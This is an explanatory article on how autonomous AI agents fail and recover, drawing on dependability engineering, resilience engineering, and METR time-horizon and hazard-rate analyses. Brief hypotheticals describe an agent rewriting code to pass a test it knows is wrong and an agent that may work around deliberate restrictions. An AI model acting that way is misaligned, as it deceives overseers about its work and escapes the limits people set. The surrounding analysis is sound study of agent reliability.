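# How autonomous AI agents can fail safely and recover from their own errors

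## Preventing failure and recovering from it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. The model only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email, and returns the results to the model. The harness also keeps a record of what has happened and handles retries, permissions and stops. Each pass through this loop is a step. Agents now carry out tasks of hundreds or thousands of steps, often with nobody watching each one.

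A mistake can do more damage in a longer task. A chatbot that misreads a document gives its user one bad answer, but if an agent misreads a document early in a long task, every later step may rest on the misreading, and some of those steps may spend money or delete files. Developers can try to make such mistakes rarer. They can also assume that mistakes will happen, and build the agent and its harness to limit the damage and let the work continue.

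Engineers argued over how to balance preventing failure and recovering from it long before AI agents existed. Specialists in dependable computing worked out how computers can keep running when parts of them break. Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that held its first symposium in Sweden in 2004, studies how people and organizations cope with events they did not plan for, in settings such as cockpits, hospitals and power plants. Neither field was developed for language models, so their ideas apply to agents by analogy, and some fit better than others.

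### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures because a system can recover after one has occurred and before it leads to the next. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. With an agent, the state that can be wrong includes both the agent's own record and whatever the agent has changed in the world.

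Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to prepare and send the month's invoices to 400 customers. The agent's instructions include a note saying that column C of the price list holds prices before tax. That was true a year ago, but an employee has since changed the column to include tax. The outdated note is the fault, and it stays dormant until the agent uses it. At step 12, the agent copies the note's wrong description of column C into its working record, which creates an error that has not yet harmed anyone. Over the next three hundred steps, the agent adds tax to prices that already include it, and the error spreads to a spreadsheet and then to 400 draft invoices. The failure occurs at step 340, when the agent sends the invoices and charges customers tax twice.

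The chain can continue outside the wholesaler's office. According to Avižienis and colleagues, one system's failure reaches the next system as a fault. A customer's payment software may accept the inflated invoice and pay it.

Where the chain starts is partly a matter of judgment. One investigator might blame the note, another the employee who changed the column without correcting the note, and a third the agent, which could have read the column's heading. The fault can also be in the language model itself, which may misread a correct note on one run and read it properly on the next. Engineers call a fault elusive when they cannot reliably reproduce the conditions that trigger it, and solid when they can.

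Many errors never become failures. Whether one does depends first on the system's structure, especially its redundancy. If the harness compared every draft with the total in the wholesaler's order system, it would detect the mismatch before the agent sent anything. It also depends on what the system does next, since it may never need the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it. If all 400 customers had been on contracts with their own fixed prices, the agent would never have used column C, and the wrong entry would have had no effect. An error that is present but undetected is latent. The invoice error is latent from step 12 to step 340, and correcting it during that time means changing one line and recalculating. After step 340, it means correcting 400 invoices and making many phone calls.

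Whether a system has failed also depends on what it is for, which the written specification may describe badly. If the wholesaler's request had told the agent to add tax to column C, an agent that followed it would have met its specification and still overcharged the customers. Avižienis and colleagues treat this as a fault in the specification, which people may discover only through its consequences. Agents are very vulnerable to such faults because people instruct them in ordinary language and leave a lot unsaid.

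This tradition calls the two aims fault prevention and fault tolerance. Fault prevention keeps faults from arising. Fault tolerance avoids failure when faults are present, by detecting errors and recovering from them. Finding and removing existing faults, and estimating how many remain, support both. For the invoice agent, prevention would include updating the note, renaming the column and using a more careful model. Tolerance would include the comparison with the order system, or a saved copy of the work from before step 12 that the agent could return to.

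Tolerance techniques can also fail. Engineers measure a technique by its coverage, the probability that it works when an error of the relevant kind occurs. Comparing invoices with the order system catches wrong totals very well but doesn't catch a correct invoice sent to the wrong address. Coverage also drops when the check shares a fault with the thing it checks. If the order system computed its totals from the same column on the same wrong assumption, the two figures would agree and the invoices would go out. Similarly, a second copy of a model may share the faults of the first copy whose work it reviews.

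### Resilience and brittleness

"Resilience" sounds like a name for everything on the tolerance side, but people use the word for quite different abilities. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and one of the founders of resilience engineering, sorted the uses into four groups. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future*, distinguishes:

- **Rebound**, the return to normal after a shock. An agent whose connection drops, and which picks up the task where it left off, has rebounded.
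- **Robustness**, the ability to absorb a wide range of disturbances. An agent is robust against slow websites if its developers foresaw slow websites and told the harness to wait and try again.
- **Graceful extensibility**, the ability to stretch and keep working when a surprise goes beyond what the system normally handles. An agent might find that a supplier has replaced its ordering website overnight, work out which part of the order it can still place, and ask a person about the rest.
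- **Sustained adaptability**, the ability to go on adapting over a long period as conditions change. This belongs less to a single run of an agent than to the whole arrangement of models, harness and staff, which has to remain adjustable when the tools and the work are no longer what they were.

The distinction between robustness and graceful extensibility matters most for agents. Retry rules and input checks make an agent robust to the kinds of trouble that someone anticipated. More rules cover more kinds of trouble, but they can't cover every kind. Graceful extensibility concerns how the agent behaves when it meets trouble that its rules don't cover.

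*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past the boundary of what it can handle. The boundary moves, and the people responsible for a system tend to be overconfident about where it lies. Woods explains that workers near the trouble anticipate bottlenecks and fill the gaps themselves, so the system looks sturdier from a distance than it is. If that is right, replacing such a worker with an agent could expose brittleness that the worker had been compensating for. For example, a clerk who has sent a company's invoices for years would probably notice if the totals looked high.

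A system close to its boundary is short of what Woods calls capacity for maneuver. Current demands have used up most of its ability to respond, leaving little for the next event. For an agent, this capacity would include the steps and money left in its budget, the space left in its context (the text the model can consider at once), and the attention of anyone who can answer its questions. An agent can complete every step correctly and still be running out of all of these.

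Woods describes three ways systems break down at the boundary. One is decompensation, in which disturbances pile up faster than the system can deal with them and exhaust its capacity to respond. For example, an agent that spends most of its budget reconnecting to an unreliable database has little left when the disk fills up. Anticipating trouble well offsets this risk.

Groups can also meet their own goals in ways that make the common goal harder to reach. For example, one agent might delete temporary files to free space on a server while another needs those files to finish a backup. Fixing this requires coordination across roles and levels, which is difficult if neither agent's record includes the other.

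The remaining pattern is getting stuck in outdated approaches, where a system keeps to its plan while evidence builds up that the plan no longer fits. For example, an agent might keep rewriting a program to pass a test after it is clear from the logs that the test is wrong. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Managers under pressure to keep to schedule had discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. It helps to revise one's picture of the situation before a collapse forces the revision.

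The evidence behind these patterns comes from case studies of intensive care staff, emergency departments, fire crews and armies. It does not show that language models break down in the same proportions or for the same reasons. The patterns are useful as a list of things to look for in the record of a failed agent.

### Recovery-oriented computing

Around 2001, computer scientists at Berkeley and Stanford came to a similar view by studying why internet services kept going down. They called their program recovery-oriented computing. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) argued that designers of highly available computers had relied on three assumptions: that hardware and software could have negligible failure rates, that designers could predict how systems fail, and that maintenance was free of error. None of these held for a large website, which ran so many machines that even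 rare faults caused frequent failures. Google then ran about 8,000 machines, so a memory fault that struck 1% of them in a year meant more than one failure a week.

Human error undermined the assumption about maintenance. *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (Fox, 2002) reports surveys in which operators' mistakes caused more than half of outages. This finding applies fairly well to agents, because an agent that changes settings or repairs a server is doing an operator's job. It makes the kind of mistake an operator makes, taking a wrong action for a plausible reason, and has less in common with a disk that wears out.

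The group's quantitative argument starts from a common formula for availability, the share of time in which a system is in service:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time a system runs correctly before something breaks. Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the average time it takes to restore service afterwards. A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and needs 10 hours to repair has an availability of 1,000 / 1,010, or 99.01%. Availability improves if the system runs longer between failures or recovers faster.

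| | Hours between failures | Hours to repair | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 99.01% |
| Halve the repair time | 1,000 | 5 | 99.50% |
| Double the time between failures | 2,000 | 10 | 99.50% |
| Do both | 2,000 | 5 | 99.75% |

Halving the repair time raises availability exactly as much as doubling the time between failures. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by MTTF gives 1 / (1 + MTTR/MTTF), so availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. When failures are rare, the share of time lost is close to that ratio, here 10/1,000 or 1%. Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) make the same point in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, where they write that a tenfold cut in recovery time is worth as much as a tenfold increase in the time between failures.

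If preventing failures and speeding up recovery are worth the same, the case for working on recovery needs other reasons. One is that recovery time is easier to measure. Disk manufacturers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which few customers could ever check, whereas anyone can time a repair. Another is that users notice short outages less. In April 2002 eBay had a 280-minute outage that made the news. Fox points out that one six-minute outage a week would have given about the same availability over a year, and hardly anyone would have noticed. There was also some evidence that the approach worked. When the group redesigned a satellite ground station's control software so that parts of it could restart separately, recovery became three to four times faster.

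Brown and Patterson still saw a role for prevention, since good hardware and well-tested software would reduce how often a system had to fall back on its recovery mechanisms. But they insisted that recovery mechanisms can themselves fail. Programmers rarely test recovery code, because the conditions that trigger it are rare, so it is often faulty when a system needs it. They proposed triggering it on purpose during normal operation, putting human operators through realistic drills, and designing systems on the assumption that something else will go wrong during a repair. An agent harness's undo function may likewise fail when it is needed if nobody has ever run it.

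The approach also depended on features of websites that agents lack. Candea and colleagues name as an advantage that a website handles huge numbers of short requests, so a restart loses very little work. An agent restarted at step 300 may lose hours of work. Restarts also work best on elusive faults. Candea and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of the application and hardware faults behind unplanned downtime are transient, so a reboot clears them. The outdated note in the invoice example is a solid fault, because an agent that starts again with the same instructions will read the same note and overcharge the same customers.

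### Harm that downtime does not measure

The availability formula measures only time out of service. That suits a website, where the main harm of a failure is that people cannot use the site. But an agent's error can do lasting harm in a few seconds while the system is running normally.

The invoice agent could get the amounts right but shift the address list by one row, so that each customer receives the next customer's invoice and bank details. It would send all 400 emails in less than a minute. Suppose someone notices at once, takes the agent offline for ten minutes and fixes the list. If this happened once in 1,000 hours, availability would be 99.98%, higher than in any row of the table above, but strangers would still have the customers' bank details, and no repair could retrieve them.

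The doubled tax raises a different problem because the failure gives no signal. An invoice with the wrong total looks like any other invoice, so a log of the agent's running time would show uninterrupted service until the first customer complained. Measuring repair time from that complaint would leave out the weeks when the agent was issuing incorrect invoices.

Avižienis and colleagues treat availability as one of several attributes of a dependable system. They define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, and integrity as the absence of improper alterations to the system. They note that availability and safety can conflict. An agent that stops whenever it is unsure will be less available but may be much safer, provided it stops in a state where nothing further can go wrong. They call a failure catastrophic when its harm exceeds the benefit of correct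 service by orders of magnitude. An average over many hours of good running is the wrong measure for such failures.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that a reliable system can still be unsafe. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a person who fires a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable both times, but whether firing it is safe depends on the surroundings. Leveson adds that most major accidents happen while systems are operating with high reliability. An agent that deletes exactly the files it set out to delete is reliable in this sense, even if deleting them causes harm.

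### Leveson's objection

Leveson also strongly criticizes the idea that safety research should turn from prevention towards resilience. She is responding to Erik Hollnagel, another founder of resilience engineering, who distinguishes "Safety-I", which tries to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong, from "Safety-II", which tries to ensure that as many things as possible go right. She and Hollnagel edited the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering* together with Woods.

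Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel writes that accident analysis and risk assessment usually assume designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson replies that in forty years she has never met an engineer who believed this. Engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns", and they would have no reason to assess risk if they thought they had foreseen everything. She is puzzled that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking current practices and then recommends keeping them and adding Safety-II. She expects more accidents if organizations move money and attention from proven methods of prevention to the adaptability of front-line workers.

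Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, partly supports her on the label. He observes that Hollnagel invented the term "Safety I" and that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses it, so the debate has really had only one side. But Hollnagel's position is milder than the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II suggests. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that he does not suggest Safety-I practices are holding progress back.

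The resilience side's fullest answer is *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020), which appeared shortly before Leveson's paper and so is not a direct reply to her. Provan and colleagues say that adaptability builds on central control and does not replace it. They admit that earlier writers, among whom they count Leveson, often set their work against existing practice and so encouraged the belief that control and adaptability cannot coexist. They argue that plans and procedures are always incomplete, because the world changes and goals conflict in ways no planner foresaw. People will therefore depart from the plan anyway, and an organization does better to guide them than to demand conformity. Yet they also describe the older approach as resting on a belief that the plan is substantially complete, which is very close to the description Leveson rejects.

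Leveson's complaint about caricature therefore seems largely justified, but it does not resolve the underlying disagreement. *safe by design* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, attributes that disagreement to different views of human adaptation. Leveson thinks that if operators must improvise to keep a system safe, its designers have not finished controlling its hazards, while resilience engineers think designers never finish doing so.

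Both sides offer useful ideas for agents, and Leveson's are easier to apply immediately. She recommends eliminating a hazard if possible, otherwise making it less frequent, and finally reducing its impact. In hospitals, for example, connectors that physically do not fit together prevent a nurse from joining a feeding tube to an oxygen line, and they do so better than a rule about checking or an alarm after the event. The wholesaler could likewise give the agent an account that can draft invoices but cannot send them. An instruction to double-check the totals would be weaker, and a process for recalling wrong invoices would be weaker still. Leveson writes that the safest course is usually to provide both prevention and a way to reverse a hazard before it causes a loss.

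Leveson also accepts that operators can rescue a situation if the design allows it. They need to be able to see that something has gone wrong and to get accurate information in time to act. The same holds for an agent, which gets information about the world only from what the harness passes back to it. If no tool ever returns the customers' previous totals, the agent is unlikely to detect that this month's are too high.

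The resilience argument is harder to transfer to AI agents. Provan and colleagues write that "people, and only people" can adapt to a complex and changing world. Language models can now do some of this, but the case for giving front-line workers freedom to adapt rests on studies of trained staff who know their workplace and are accountable for what they do. Those studies provide little evidence about how much freedom an agent should have. An agent that is good at working around a broken website may be equally good at working around a deliberate restriction.

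## The mathematics of errors in long tasks

The longer an agent's task, the more chances it has to go wrong. Simple formulas show how fast those chances add up, how much recovery helps and when it does harm. Researchers have also fitted such formulas to real agents' test results, hoping to learn from the shape of the curve whether agents recover from their mistakes. But agents that recover and agents that never do can produce the same curve.

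### When nothing corrects an error

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of earlier steps, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. With 99% accuracy per step, it completes ten steps 90% of the time and a hundred steps 37% of the time. At that accuracy, the invoice agent, which sent its emails at step 340, would reach that step without an error about 3% of the time.

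To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, set p^t equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(0.5), and so

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error when p = 0.99, and 693 steps when p = 0.999. When errors are rare, this 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes errors one-tenth as often can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

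*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same formula for any required success rate s, with ln(s) in place of ln(0.5), and points out that small gains in accuracy per step can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish. Going from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the 50% length from 69 steps to 138. Tasks must be much shorter when the required success rate is high. At p = 0.999, an agent can go 693 steps with a 50% chance of success, 223 steps with an 80% chance, and only 10 steps with a 99% chance.

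Sinha and colleagues describe constant accuracy and no correction as simplifying assumptions. In their experiments, accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. They also acknowledge that models may correct some mistakes. Falling accuracy makes success on a long task less likely than p^t, while correction makes it more likely. Since some errors are harmless, it is safer to read p as the chance that a step adds no error that would spoil the task if left uncorrected.

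### Adding recovery

Now suppose that the agent, its harness or a second model checks every step and triggers a repair when something looks wrong. Four numbers describe the arrangement:

- e is the error rate, the chance that the agent makes an error at a step.
- c is the check's coverage, here the share of errors it catches.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the check flags a correct step.
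- q is the chance that a repair does lasting damage, whether or not anything needed repair.

The chance of failure at each step is then

e(1 − c) + ecq + (1 − e)fq

The three terms represent errors the check misses, errors it catches but the repair makes permanent, and correct steps that a needless repair spoils. The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers in the table are invented. All four rows assume one error in a hundred steps.

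| | Failure rate per step | 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.01000 | 69 steps |
| The check catches 90% of errors, and repairs are perfect | 0.00100 | 693 steps |
| One repair in ten does lasting damage | 0.00190 | about 364 steps |
| The check also flags 5% of correct steps | 0.00685 | about 101 steps |

Perfect repair gives the same benefit as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors. Most of that benefit disappears in the last row. In a thousand steps, the agent makes ten errors and the check catches nine, but the check also flags about 50 of the 990 correct steps. One in ten of those needless repairs does damage, which causes about five failures, over 70% of the total. The missed error causes one more, and bad repairs to real errors cause about one.

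Checking helps only if it brings the failure rate below e. Rearranging the formula gives the condition

q < ec / (ec + (1 − e)f)

The right-hand side is the share of alarms that are real. In the example it is 9 out of about 58, or 15%. If repairs do damage more often than that, the agent would do better without the check.

The same check can also go from useful to harmful when the model improves. Suppose a better model makes one error in a thousand steps, and the developer keeps the old check and repair procedure. The check now raises about 50 false alarms for every real one, and the 50% length is about 133 steps with the check, compared with 693 without it. A developer who upgrades the model would therefore need to retest the recovery mechanisms.

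Catching more errors does little for the agent in the last row. Raising c from 90% to 99% extends the 50% length from 101 steps to 114. Halving the false alarms instead extends it to 158, and halving the damage done by repairs extends it to 176. Saving a copy of the work before each repair could reduce that damage.

The formula assumes that the check catches an error at the step where it occurs or not at all, although a later check could still catch a latent one. It also leaves out the time and money that repairs take.

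### Measuring tasks by human time

Steps are a poor unit for comparing agents, because one agent may need a single step to write a program that takes another agent twenty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

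METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff measure this. They pay software engineers and other specialists to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually take the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

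ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means success drops more steeply. Statisticians call this a logistic curve, or log-logistic to stress that it uses the logarithm of time.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon also does not count steps. METR regards a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. The 400 invoices would be a short task by this standard, even though the agent needs hundreds of steps. A long time horizon therefore does not guarantee that an agent can repeat a simple operation hundreds of times without a mistake.

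### Constant and falling hazard rates

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's early results might fit a model even simpler than the logistic curve, a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. If it is constant, an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first. This is the p^t formula with minutes of human time in place of steps. Like a radioactive atom, each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon.

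If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon determines the agent's chance of success at every task length. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its original study, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

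Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". People seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have corrected failed subtasks more often, but Ord also noted that METR had pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

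In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. Hamilton (2026) used it because it lets the hazard rate change over time. The chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes over time. If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment. Doubling the time multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1). For example, when k = 0.6, each doubling lowers the hazard by 24%.

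Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Better models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton concluded that agents overcome problems as they go rather than accumulating errors and getting worse, but cautioned that the estimates rest on limited data.

On 4 February 2026, Ord accepted the main result. Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains, so a better fit alone would not have settled the matter. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord says the agents' values of k cluster around 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models.

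The difference in k matters a great deal away from the 50% horizon. If two agents and a person all have the same 50% horizon, the Weibull formula gives these success rates at other lengths:

| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (agents, by Ord's account) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon itself | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

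A lower k raises an agent's success rate on long tasks but lowers it on short ones, which is worst for anyone who needs near-certainty. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of almost nine minutes if its hazard were constant, but only about half a minute if k were 0.6.

### Recovery or a mixture of tasks

A falling hazard, which Hamilton reads as a sign of recovery, may instead reflect differences between tasks. METR's data record only whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes a person, not when a run went wrong. The hazard "at minute 60" therefore comes from comparing tasks of about an hour with longer ones, which may differ in much more than length.

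Ord had already described the problem in a footnote to the 2025 paper. If some tasks are harder than others per minute, the hazard can be constant on each task and still appear to fall across the whole set. Suppose an agent that never corrects its errors has an 80% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 20% chance for each hour of a hard one. If the tasks are split evenly between easy and hard, it succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks. On four-hour tasks, it succeeds on 41% of the easy ones (0.8^4) and 0.2% of the hard ones (0.2^4), or 21% overall. This is almost exactly what the Weibull curve gives for k = 0.6, and far above the 6% for a constant hazard. The apparent hazard falls because the agent fails most hard tasks early, so most of the longer tasks it completes are easy ones.

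My example matches the Weibull curve less well on short tasks. At a quarter of the horizon, it gives a success rate of 81%, compared with 74% for the Weibull curve. A different spread of difficulty would remove this gap, because every Weibull curve with k below 1 equals some mixture of constant-hazard curves. For the same reason, no amount of success-and-failure data of this kind could rule out a mixture.

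METR's tasks vary a lot in difficulty. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded on all six attempts at only one task in 64. Cotra (2026) reports a similar pattern in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

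The link between length and difficulty is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Under a constant hazard, where each minute of human time carries the same risk, a 30-minute task would carry fifteen times the risk of a 2-minute one. The near-flat stretch is hard to reconcile with that, and it suggests that what a task involves can matter more than how long it takes.

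METR's logistic curve, which does not model when an agent fails, describes the data about as well as the Weibull curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favored the logistic. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but diverge at the extremes. Ord notes that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is one twentieth of the logistic estimate. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates could take more than 10,000 tasks.

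A constant hazard doesn't show that an agent recovers poorly, either. In the illustration with the checker, the agent repairs most of its errors, yet its failure rate is the same at every step, so its hazard is constant. Recovery at a steady rate has the same effect on the hazard as a lower error rate. Ord's original reading of a constant hazard as a sign of poor recovery was therefore no safer than Hamilton's reading of a falling one. To find out whether agents recover, researchers have to examine where errors occur in the runs and what the agent does next.

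### The figures of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. In METR's original study, which covered models up to early 2025, it doubled every seven months.

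Faisal does not give a success rate for the work week, but METR's headline figure is normally the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at about 13 hours, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 would put it at about six. These figures are calculated from the formulas above, not measured by METR. Even a measured 80% horizon is not an independent estimate, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, as it explains in a January note on the limits of its method (METR, 2026). If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which can lower the agent's 80% horizon even though it has become no worse at any task.

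The long horizons are also imprecise because few tasks are long enough to test them. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human completion times are estimates. Choices in the analysis also affect long horizons more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

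The growth trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and they rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. However, a steady past trend doesn't settle what comes next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four reasonable statistical models that fit the earlier data equally well but give very different forecasts.

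Nguyen and Fithian caution that a tenfold increase in an agent's horizon doesn't always reflect the same amount of improvement. Task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours.

### How the figures carry over to real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) presents data on how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more easily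 checked tasks in METR's original set.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap at 80% success, using OpenAI's data and figures Google published for its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to Faisal, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Naam then estimates the same models' horizons on METR's scale from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Those estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal horizons.

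Naam concludes that charts based on METR's tasks badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Some overstatement is plausible for reasons METR itself gives. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks and when people graded the whole result. Its human completion times also come from people new to the project. An experienced employee would finish sooner, so using that employee's time would shorten the horizon even if the agent performed the same.

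The size of the gap is less certain. Naam compares internal data with an extrapolation from other benchmarks, not with METR's own measurements of the same models. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a constant hazard, that cuts the 80% horizon from about a third to about an eleventh of the 50% horizon on possible tasks. If 20% are impossible, any chance of error on the rest keeps the agent below 80%, however short the tasks are.

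OpenAI's numbers fit this explanation. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours or more. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would then be 40 minutes or more, much longer than Naam's 16 minutes. Such a gap would arise if agents did some kinds of work well, such as checking training runs, and often failed at others, or if some requests were impossible. If so, a company would learn more from separate success rates for each kind of work than from a single horizon.

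Other tests suggest that models do poorly at work without a clear right answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Recovery may also be harder in tasks like these. A programming agent can run a test and see that its code fails, but an agent with a weak research plan may get no such signal, so it probably catches a smaller share of its errors.

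## What benchmarks show about errors that spread

The share of tasks an agent completes does not show how its failures developed. A wrong entry in the agent's record may distort every later calculation, as the wholesaler's tax error did. Earlier mistakes may make new ones more likely, or the agent may lose track of an instruction it was following an hour before. To tell these causes apart, researchers have altered agents' records mid-task, restarted failed runs from different steps, and read more than a thousand failures action by action.

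*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, warns that the literature often confuses the length of a task with the size of the context, and both with how long a system retains information. A task can take thousands of steps without filling the context if the harness keeps summarizing the record. Failures late in a long task can therefore have causes that a larger context would not fix.

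### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues built a simple task to test how well a model carries out instructions. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given each step and all the information it needs, any failure must come from carrying out the instruction rather than from poor planning or missing knowledge.

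They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had, so an old mistake could not make a later turn count as wrong. The fall in accuracy mentioned in the previous section therefore means the models were making new mistakes more often.

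This could have been an effect of the growing text or of the mistakes in it. To find out which, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers of which a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy drops when the history contains no errors, the length of the text is responsible, and any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the errors.

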